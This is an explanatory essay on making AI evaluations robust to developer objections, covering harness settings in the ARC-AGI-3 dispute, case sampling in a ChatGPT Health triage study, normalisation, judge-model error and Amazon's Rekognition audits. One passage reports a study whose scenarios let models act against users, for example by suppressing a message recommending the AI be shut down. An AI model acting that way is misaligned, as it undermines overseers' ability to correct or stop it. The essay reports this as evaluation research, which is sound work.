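# Designing AI evaluations that withstand methodological challenge from the developer

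## What is being disputed when a developer contests an evaluation?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how and how often it fails. Developers, the organisations that build the systems, run many evaluations themselves, and so do outsiders such as government institutes, universities, journalists and firms with products to sell. Whoever tests a system and reports the result is the evaluator. When an outside evaluator publishes an unfavourable result, the developer often replies that the method was wrong. It may say that the evaluator used the wrong settings, picked unusual cases, divided by the wrong number, or called something a serious failure that wasn't one.

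Some of these replies are right. Telling which ones takes some knowledge of how test results are produced, because a result like "the system failed 40% of the time" depends on a series of choices, and evaluators have little settled practice to guide them. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

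### From a question to a headline figure

In September 2026 Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, published a test of chatbots as shopping advisers. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the company put 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen to free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each service each question five times. The headline figure was that 86% of the questions "produced a repeatable factual conflict". This small study illustrates nearly every choice an evaluator has to make.

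The dispute starts with the question the evaluation is meant to answer. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body with ten governmental members), advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, and then exactly what they are measuring, before they choose any test items. "Good shopping advice" could mean correct prices, sensible recommendations, or the same answer on two different days, and a test of one gives little evidence about the others.

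The evaluator must then choose which system to test, since "ChatGPT" is several models behind several interfaces. Many evaluators use the API, which lets other software send requests to a model, because it is easy to automate, but its results can differ from the product's. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reported on a comparison in which OpenAI's API often cited the same websites as ChatGPT but less often the same pages. Results can also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tasks, manages its memory and tools, and records its answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) independently of developers, found that switching the scaffold, the part of the harness that operates an AI agent, changed scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for one model and up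 to 15% for another.

A developer can also dispute the choice of cases. Nobody has a list of all the shopping questions that people put to chatbots, and a different 220 might have given a different figure. A case set can include items that don't belong in it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. By their reading, complying would clearly break the rules on one prompt, arguably on seven, and not at all on the other two. Cases can also be left out of a run. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested two of its own models, because of infrastructure trouble.

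Models answer differently from one run to the next, so the evaluator also has to decide how many outputs to collect. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting on a science test of 198 questions and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as widely between runs with nothing changed, so the settings may not explain the range.

Someone has to score the answers, or something does: very often a second language model, the "judge". Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes need not fall evenly. Chouldechova and colleagues write the measured failure rate as

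measured rate = (share of real failures the judge catches × true rate) + (share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

and give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. The first system comes out at 46% and the second at 60%. (The numbers work if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable answers, against 90% and 30% for the second.) The whole gap of 14 points comes from the judge.

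Once responses are scored, the evaluator has to choose what to divide the count of failures by, or compare it with. This choice is called normalisation. Product.ai divided by the number of questions. If a "conflict" means that the services disagree, one service that consistently gives a different price is enough to make a question count, even when the other three are right. Dividing by the number of answers would have produced a different figure, probably a lower one. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a more extreme case, a published comparison of two methods for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The first method had, in effect, counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses complied, while the second got only one response per request. A model that complies in 1% of attempts will comply at least once in 392 with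 probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², about 98%, so the two percentages measure different things.

The last thing a developer can dispute is how the result is put into words. *Study* (Cawley, 2026), a news item on Tech.co, reported Product.ai's result as chatbots getting shopping questions wrong 86% of the time. Product.ai's result was about conflicts across questions, not errors in answers. *Validating Claims About AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a brief for policymakers, offers three questions for catching this kind of mismatch: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

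### Four kinds of objection

Each of these choices gives the developer something to object to, and the objections sort into four kinds according to the choice they attack.

| Kind | Choices under attack | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | System version, harness, settings, number of attempts | "Nobody uses our system like that." |
| Sampling | Which cases, and how many | "Those cases are not typical." |
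| Normalisation | What the evaluator divides by or compares with | "Out of how many? Worse than what?" |
| Severity | Which outputs count as failures, and how grave they are | "That answer was fine, or the slip was trivial." |

OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, was about test conditions, while the argument over a study of its health product, ChatGPT Health, was about the sample of cases. A dispute can also be about the severity of failures, which a plain success rate does not show. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's code are not comparable, but each counts as one failure. The paper also cites an analysis of web agents in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a violation of the safety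 policy. An objection about severity can therefore help or hurt the developer, because an evaluator who re-examines the outputs may find the result worse than the headline figure suggested.

The table has no separate row for complaints about wording because an overstated sentence goes beyond the test result in one or more of the same four ways. It applies the result to another version of the product, applies it to a wider set of uses, changes the denominator, or describes a more serious failure than the one observed. Tech.co's sentence changed the denominator and described a more serious failure.

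### Existence claims and prevalence claims

How much an objection weakens an evaluation depends on what the evaluator claimed. An existence claim is that the system can fail in a certain way, such as "This chatbot can invent a product recall." A prevalence claim is about how often the system fails in a defined population of uses, such as "This chatbot invents a recall in 3% of shopping conversations."

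One genuine recorded output is enough to establish the existence claim. The sampling objection doesn't apply, because deliberately searching for a failure is a legitimate way to show that it exists. The normalisation objection doesn't apply either, because the claim has no denominator. A developer who answers "but that is one conversation in ten thousand" has conceded the claim and is now disputing prevalence, which may well be the more important subject. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exclude red teaming from their critique. Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and its purpose is to provide an "existence proof", so nobody computes a rate.

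The other two kinds of objection still apply. If the evaluator altered the system until it failed, the developer can fairly ask whether anyone will ever encounter that failure outside the altered system. If the output wasn't a failure at all, the claim has no support.

That second risk is larger than it looks when a judge model did the scoring. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide which of two models had answered better on 500 prompts, then repeated the exercise with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome switched between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of the prompts. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the average. A claim that a failure exists can rest on a single verdict, which averaging can't correct. The unstable verdicts were concentrated where the two answers were nearly tied, so a verdict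 on a blatant failure is probably more reliable than that figure suggests. Even so, an evaluator who plans to publish a single damning output should read it and not rely on one automatic verdict.

A prevalence claim is open to all four kinds of objection. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical comparison that shows where these objections apply. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Nobody disputes those numbers as a description of the trial. The claim that other patients would fare the same is an inference, which a biased sample or unusual conditions can invalidate. Calling the treatment "superior" is an evaluation, which side effects or cost can overturn even when the inference is sound. Calling an AI system "unsafe" is also an evaluation.

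The usual mistake is to gather evidence for one sort of claim and then publish another. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes building scenarios in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. The first versions typically produced no cases, so the researchers changed the scenarios until the behaviour appeared. They regard this as acceptable for showing that safeguards can fail, but as a threat to nearly any other conclusion. Suppose a researcher tunes a scenario containing a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. This doesn't show that the threat caused the misbehaviour, because the researcher selected the first version for its high count, and almost any change to it would lower the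 count. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing their changes on randomly drawn versions of each scenario and randomly drawn models. Even so, they chose to study how the rate shifts when one feature of a scenario changes, and put little weight on the absolute rate.

### What each side stands to gain

The developer knows better than anyone how it trained the model and which settings its products use, and outside tests sometimes get these details wrong. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, which ChatGPT does not do.

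The developer also gains the most from doubt about an evaluation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem*, a textbook chapter on who wants what from a benchmark, lists reputation, funding and market share as a developer's reasons to distort a measurement. Baack et al. (2026) argue that developers publicise a subset of benchmark results chosen to show off a model's strengths. Developers probably scrutinise a harness less closely when their model scores well on it than when it scores badly.

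Other industries show how far this can go. *The Science for Profit Model*, a study of corporate influence on research, reports that the tobacco industry promoted a rule under which regulators would reject any study in which exposure failed to at least double the risk of harm. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer and heart disease by roughly 20% to 30%, so this rigorous-sounding rule would have excluded the finding however well it was measured. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* found a subtler version in two tobacco companies' submissions on plain cigarette packaging, which held published studies to "unrealistic and perfectionist criteria" while leaving out the industry's own research on packaging. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) set out to list the tactics that such campaigns share across five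 industries and organisations.

A developer's stake in the result doesn't make a particular objection wrong. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92.1%), and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding. That gap is a good reason to check industry trials carefully, but it can't show that any one of them is mistaken, and part of it may come from companies paying for trials they already expect to win. A developer's objection should likewise be checked carefully without being presumed wrong. Whether the harness discarded the model's reasoning, for example, doesn't depend on who raises the issue.

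Evaluators have interests as well. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists relevance, traffic, revenue and favouritism towards one's own model. A company that checks product claims benefits if shoppers distrust chatbots. The firm LLM Listed was more open about its interest. Its press release *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) announces both a critical study and the launch of the firm's "AI Brand Protection" service. Access to unreleased models or internal information gives evaluators a reason to be gentle instead. The testing organisation METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top.

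### When a finding withstands challenge

If interests can't settle an objection, another standard is needed. From here on, a finding counts as withstanding challenge if its conclusion holds under every defensible alternative choice, or if the evaluator's report states under which choices it fails.

The same evaluation data can support one claim but not another. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had a single judge model score them under twelve sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions, so an evaluator who published only the 37.5% figure would be open to challenge. But DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve sets, so the claim that it was the worst of these six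 models on these requests withstands objections to the wording. The claim that GLM-5 is less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not, because the order of those two depends on the instructions. Zhang also counts MiniMax M2's place at the safe end as stable, which seems generous, because in about half of the statistical resamples its order relative to GPT-4.1 reversed between one set of instructions and another.

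A sensitivity analysis repeats an analysis under other defensible choices to see whether the conclusion changes. In its fullest form, called multiverse analysis, researchers run many combinations of these choices. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran a published study under 3,072 reasonable combinations and matched all four of its original outcomes in only six, or 0.2%. Matching all four is a strict test, but in about a third of the combinations at least one of the original claims lost its statistical significance.

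The weak point of the standard is the word "defensible". *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that running many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that there is no "correct" set of alternatives to run. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) concedes that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards one has chosen. This problem probably has no complete solution, but a workable test is whether someone could have justified the choice from the question alone, before knowing how it would affect the answer. Rewording a judge's instructions passes this test. The tobacco industry's demand that a risk be doubled before it counts fails, because nothing in the question "does second-hand smoke cause disease?" suggests that a 25% increase in risk should be treated as none. Since no one can run every alternative, Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible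 ones in advance and reporting their results alongside the main result.

The evaluator needs to convince third parties, such as a regulator, a customer or another researcher, but does not need the developer's agreement. These third parties can check the developer's objection by looking up whether the conclusion changes when the evaluator makes the other choice. Requiring the developer's agreement would give it a veto, because a company with a product to protect can always ask for one more control. Its agreement would not prove much either, since a developer may accept a badly designed test that makes its product look good.

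## Was the system tested under fair conditions?

Most AI systems do better under some settings than others, so a developer can nearly always point to a setup in which its system would have scored higher. How much that matters depends on the question the evaluator was trying to answer and how much the result changes under the other setup. A 2026 dispute over a set of puzzle games is instructive because the evaluator eventually ran the test both ways and published both results.

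### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, launched the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. They score higher by winning and by using fewer actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished.

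Twenty-five of the games are public. Official scores come from a separate "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize sends to a developer's model only if the developer agrees not to retain the data. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so a score on one set can't substitute for a score on the other.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported early scores of only 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's staff then reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to see where the models went wrong. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The low score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten the game Pokémon FireRed. Inspired by ARC Prize's analysis, OpenAI's researchers looked at how Sol had played.

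OpenAI concluded that the harness caused much of the trouble. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game afresh every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the games with two API settings turned on: "retained reasoning", which keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

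This objection was strong because it named a mechanism and included a measurement of its effect on games that anyone can play. But the comparison changed both settings at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The 38.3% should also be compared with the 13.3%, not with the official 7.8%, which came from a different set of games. The settings roughly tripled Sol's score, while comparing across the two sets would suggest a fivefold increase. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, a news report, compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. Opus 5 had played the semi-private games in the official harness, so that comparison doesn't show which model was better.

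ARC Prize kept its harness bare because, as The Decoder summarised it, the organisation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. In testing with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This result is a good argument against hand-crafted harnesses, but it doesn't count against what OpenAI had done, because a setting that preserves a model's reasoning contains no information about any game.

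Chollet made a similar distinction in his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder reported. He ruled out harnesses that were custom-made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings, provided they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and all API users could turn them on. He conceded that using different settings for different providers would create "a potential parity issue", but he could accept that if the settings and costs were clear to readers. In the quoted remarks, Chollet described which settings he would allow and didn't call the 7.8% wrong, though The Decoder took his concession as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

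In September ARC Prize applied the rule to OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. It ran the semi-private games in two harnesses. In what it now called the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" harness retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize reported best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $18,817. It promised to report and clearly label both conditions from then on. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter.

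| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with both settings on | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |

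The labels soon disappeared. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure, and news coverage widely compared it with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself, and noted that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement in two months. ARC Prize hasn't always been careful either. The summary table in its *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column without naming the harness.

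### What each harness measures

The Standard harness compares models playing through the same minimal interface, where each has to decide for itself what to write down. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can manage its own notes needs this score. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone thinking of building a product on Astra probably cares more about that score, because their company can switch on the same features.

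ARC Prize ran Astra in each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while Provider Adapter scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. This is odd if retained reasoning explains most of the improvement, since a model that does no reasoning should have little to retain. Compaction may matter more than OpenAI's account suggests. But ARC Prize, like OpenAI, changed both features together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

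ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average of several, so small differences, such as the gap between 98.6% at the maximum effort level and 99.9% at a lower one, could easily be due to chance.

The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, against 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's summary table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with the Provider Adapter, behind GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. So the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is the better player withstands challenge only if the harness is specified. The claim that GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol withstands challenge because it rests on two Standard scores. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also gets 97.5% with the Provider Adapter, against 49.8% in the Standard harness. Scores that close to 100% are not much use for ranking the leading models.

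OpenAI was right that the official harness withheld something its products give the model, and that this made a large difference. ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own runs of a newer model, on games that aren't public. OpenAI also advised people comparing models to rely on evaluations that use its recommended settings, on the grounds that these best match ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Its case for this is weaker because the settings are for OpenAI's products, and a fair comparison with a model from Anthropic or Google needs either the same conditions for every model or the equivalent settings for each.

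ARC Prize was right to want a common condition. The Standard harness also has the advantage of making the notes a model carries forward visible. ARC Prize staff could read Astra's notes and see the compact notation it had invented to track objects and plan moves, whereas the reasoning that the Provider Adapter retains is hidden even from them.

Where ARC Prize went wrong was in letting a bare harness pass for a neutral one.

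A harness that discards reasoning most disadvantages a model whose developer trained it to depend on that reasoning. It is also unclear whether the models were really tested under the same conditions. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of API that lacked features the Claude API already offered.

ARC Prize tries to test humans and models under the same procedure, but people remember why they made their last move, and in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions humans are tested under. ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels comes from the Provider Adapter runs.

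### Amazon's objections to tests of Rekognition

Developers raised the same kind of objection well before chatbots. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, an image-analysis service that Amazon was selling to police forces. The ACLU searched for every member of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photos (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). Rekognition assigns each possible match a confidence score and discards matches below a threshold that the user sets. The ACLU left the threshold at its default, 80%.

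Amazon replied that an 80% confidence threshold was too low for police work. A spokesperson first said it should be at least 95%, and Matt Wood, an executive in Amazon's cloud business, later said 99%. Wood reported that Amazon had repeated the test at 99% with a database of more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches.

Amazon had a point, since raising the threshold removes false matches. But it also removes genuine ones, so a false-match rate of zero means little without the number of real matches the software missed at the same threshold. The ACLU answered that Amazon had chosen the default threshold. Amazon's objection also depended on a checkable claim about how police used the product. In January 2019 Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a prominent police customer, didn't use a confidence threshold at all. For that customer at least, the ACLU's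 test was closer to real use than Amazon's.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested how well commercial systems identified the gender of people in photographs of parliamentarians. Amazon's Rekognition was wrong for about 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of the software and had not applied the 99% confidence threshold. It also said they had tested face analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, rather than face recognition, which matches a face to a known person.

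Amazon's objection that the researchers had tested an outdated version was partly right. They ran their test in August 2018 and Amazon had updated the software since, so the result couldn't establish the error rate in January 2019. It was still valid for the version customers were using in August. The natural remedy is to rerun the test, as Raji and Buolamwini had already done for three companies from an earlier audit. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women, for example, had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%.

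Amazon was also right that errors in guessing gender are not errors in matching faces. The 31% error rate for darker-skinned women measured how often Rekognition got their gender wrong, not how often it misidentified them. But the paper's claim was about gender classification, which Amazon sold as a feature, as Buolamwini pointed out in her reply. The 99% threshold was advice for matching faces, so it had little bearing on that claim. In an open letter, a group of AI researchers argued that bias in one kind of system was cause for concern about the other. That seems like a reasonable ground for testing face recognition, but the test is still needed to show whether it is biased.

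Amazon cited its own favourable tests of the newer version, but no independent evaluator ran the kind of paired test that ARC Prize later ran for OpenAI. NIST's December 2019 study of demographic differences in 189 face-recognition algorithms did not include Rekognition, because Amazon had not submitted it. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Amazon said the pause would give Congress time to pass rules, so the suspension isn't evidence about who was right on the threshold.

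### Reporting under two conditions

A good record of the test makes this kind of objection much easier to check. It should include the exact version and date, the API, the reasoning effort, the prompt, and how the harness handles memory and long histories. ARC Prize publishes its harness code, model configurations and game replays, so a developer can examine them. The record also has to cover the common harness, because that changes too. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize rewrote the standard prompt for its test of Opus 4.8 to explicitly invite the model to carry notes forward. The record should also include the required answer format, which became an issue in the ChatGPT Health study.

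Developers' own figures need the same record. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI revised Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5% after publishing its Astra announcement. The higher score came from a reasoning level that is not commercially available in Sol.

The evaluator should then run both the developer's recommended configuration and a common one. If the two lead to different conclusions, the evaluator should report both results and explain what each one measures. Chollet's rule is a sensible limit on what a developer may recommend. Some limit is necessary because a harness can greatly raise a score. TNW reports that Nvidia built one in which Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2%, cleared every level. Ideally, the developer names its configuration before anyone has seen a score (see the later discussion of methodology agreements).

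People don't always use the recommended settings, as the Washington County case showed. OpenAI advises software developers to move off its "legacy" Chat Completions API and to retain reasoning, which implies that some don't already do so. When the default, the recommendation and common practice differ, an evaluator making a claim about real-world use needs to find out which settings people use.

Every developer should get the same offer of a second run, because giving one only to the company that complains would reward complaining. The offer also needs a limit on attempts, or a developer can keep adjusting its settings until the score looks good. ARC Prize tells providers that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of optimisation. An equal offer won't make the results perfectly comparable, since a small developer may have no compaction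 feature to switch on. This is a good reason to keep the common condition.

Evaluators should report costs alongside scores, because a recommended configuration might win by using more computing power. Astra's Provider Adapter runs didn't win that way. They were cheaper at every effort level, and on the games that both harnesses solved they used 49% fewer tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill. A spending limit is also a test condition, because a harness that makes the model rethink everything each turn will hit the limit sooner. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that. An evaluator that lifts a cap for one developer should lift it for the others.

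Those twelve runs cost about $358,500, which few evaluators could afford. Two runs at a single effort level would have revealed the gap between the harnesses. Finding out which of the two settings caused it takes four runs: both off, each on alone, and both on. The public games are enough for this, since the aim is to explain a difference, not to produce an official score. An evaluator who can pay for only one condition can still publish a useful result if they always report the condition with the number, as in "28 false matches at the default 80% threshold".

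## Were the test cases a fair sample?

An evaluator can test the right version of a product under fair conditions and still learn little about how it performs in use if the test cases are unusual or too few. A shortage of cases is easy to miss when each one produces many responses. A 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, involved both problems, although in its reported replies OpenAI objected only that the cases were unusual.

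### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing how well it did triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in *Nature Medicine* that February.

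The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs. They presented each of the resulting 60 vignettes (short patient descriptions) in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether there was an "anchoring" remark (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether there was an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses.

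Each prompt asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. Three physicians decided which letter was right, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

The main finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians did. News outlets turned this into headlines such as Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

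OpenAI objected that the test didn't resemble real use. A spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of the product's real-world performance. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions over several turns. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that those questions can change the assessment of risk. The researchers ruled out follow-up questions by instructing the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask for clarification.

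This was a reasonable objection, but OpenAI didn't support it with a measurement, although it later did so in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. None of the replies in these three outlets gave a figure for how ChatGPT Health does in longer conversations. OpenAI was also best placed to describe typical use. Nature Medicine's *Peer Review File* shows that the journal's editors asked the researchers for data on how people use the product, and the researchers answered that none were available. OpenAI had analysed ChatGPT's health conversations closely enough to report that about seven in ten take place outside clinic hours, so it could probably have published a rough breakdown of how urgent they are and how many turns they last.

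### Four emergency vignettes

The narrow range of clear emergencies is probably a more serious weakness than those OpenAI reportedly raised. Only four of the 60 vignettes were emergencies for which D was the single right answer; for another 24, the physicians accepted either C or D. Those four covered just two conditions, each with and without test findings: an asthma attack, and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. Each vignette had 16 variants, which gave 64 responses in total. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64, and 28 of those 33 were for the asthma patient.

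Before publication, a reviewer noted that four vignettes were few for the study's main claim. The researchers responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. If the researchers had pooled these responses with the original 64, the headline figure would have been 33 of 192, or 17%.

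The study kept obvious emergencies separate from ones that develop gradually, which is defensible because it had found a contrast between them. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), was looser. It acknowledged that the tool generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly, but said in the same sentence that the tool under-triaged "more than half of cases that physicians determined required emergency care". That wording also covers clear-cut emergencies such as strokes, which the study had kept separate.

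How often ChatGPT Health misses a real emergency depends on which emergencies people bring to it, so neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of that rate. Suppose it misses 52% of gradual emergencies and none of the textbook ones. Its overall miss rate would be about 5% if a tenth of the emergencies people bring to it are gradual, and 26% if half are. Nobody in this dispute has published the actual share.

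Another reviewer pointed out that most consumer questions aren't urgent, and that people in an emergency are more likely to call 911. The researchers answered that some people will consult the tool anyway, and that even rare failures can cause harm at large scale. That is a good reason to test emergencies heavily, but the failure rate in such a test doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use.

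### How much information 64 responses contain

The reviewer who had counted the emergency vignettes also objected to the figure of 960. Since most of the variations barely affected the answers, the reviewer wrote, the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The researchers agreed that these were not 960 independent scenarios.

The researchers used the 16 variants to test whether details such as race or a friend's reassurance change the advice, and the best way to test that is to hold the medical case fixed. They found, for instance, that anchoring remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in the borderline vignettes. But an evaluator who repeats a case learns much less about how the system would handle other cases.

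Statisticians call responses that share a case a cluster, and they have a standard way to work out how much information a cluster contains. Score each response 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and write σ² for the variance of a single score. Write ρ for the correlation between two responses to the same vignette. The sum of m such responses has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the correlated pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

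variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the responses were independent, the variance would be σ²/m, so the bracket, or "design effect", is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. If ρ is 0, the factor is 1 and each response provides independent information. If ρ is 1, the 16 responses are identical, the factor is 16, and the 64 emergency responses contain as much information as four independent ones.

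If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the 64 responses are worth 64/8.5 ≈ 7.5 independent ones. The usual rough 95% interval for a proportion p is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the reported 51.6%, this runs from 39% to 64% with n = 64, but from 16% to 87% with n = 7.5. Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for clustering when they calculated intervals for other results, but they gave no interval for the 51.6%.

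The value of 0.5 for ρ is an assumption. A standard estimate from the four vignettes' failure counts is about 0.62, which would widen the interval to 12–91%, though four vignettes are too few to estimate ρ well. The simple interval formula is also unreliable for so small a sample. Even an effective sample size of 7.5 may be too high, because the four vignettes are two pairs, and the vignettes in each pair share a condition.

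This calculation matters only if the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the four emergencies in the test, since 64 responses are plenty for a claim about those vignettes alone. Even the wide interval is probably too narrow for a broader claim, because the formula assumes that the vignettes were drawn at random from a larger set of emergencies, and they were not.

Collecting more responses to the same vignettes would hardly have helped. As the number of responses per vignette, m, grows, the effective sample size for k vignettes approaches k/ρ, which here is 4/0.5 = 8. A thousand responses to each vignette would have raised it from 7.5 to just under 8.

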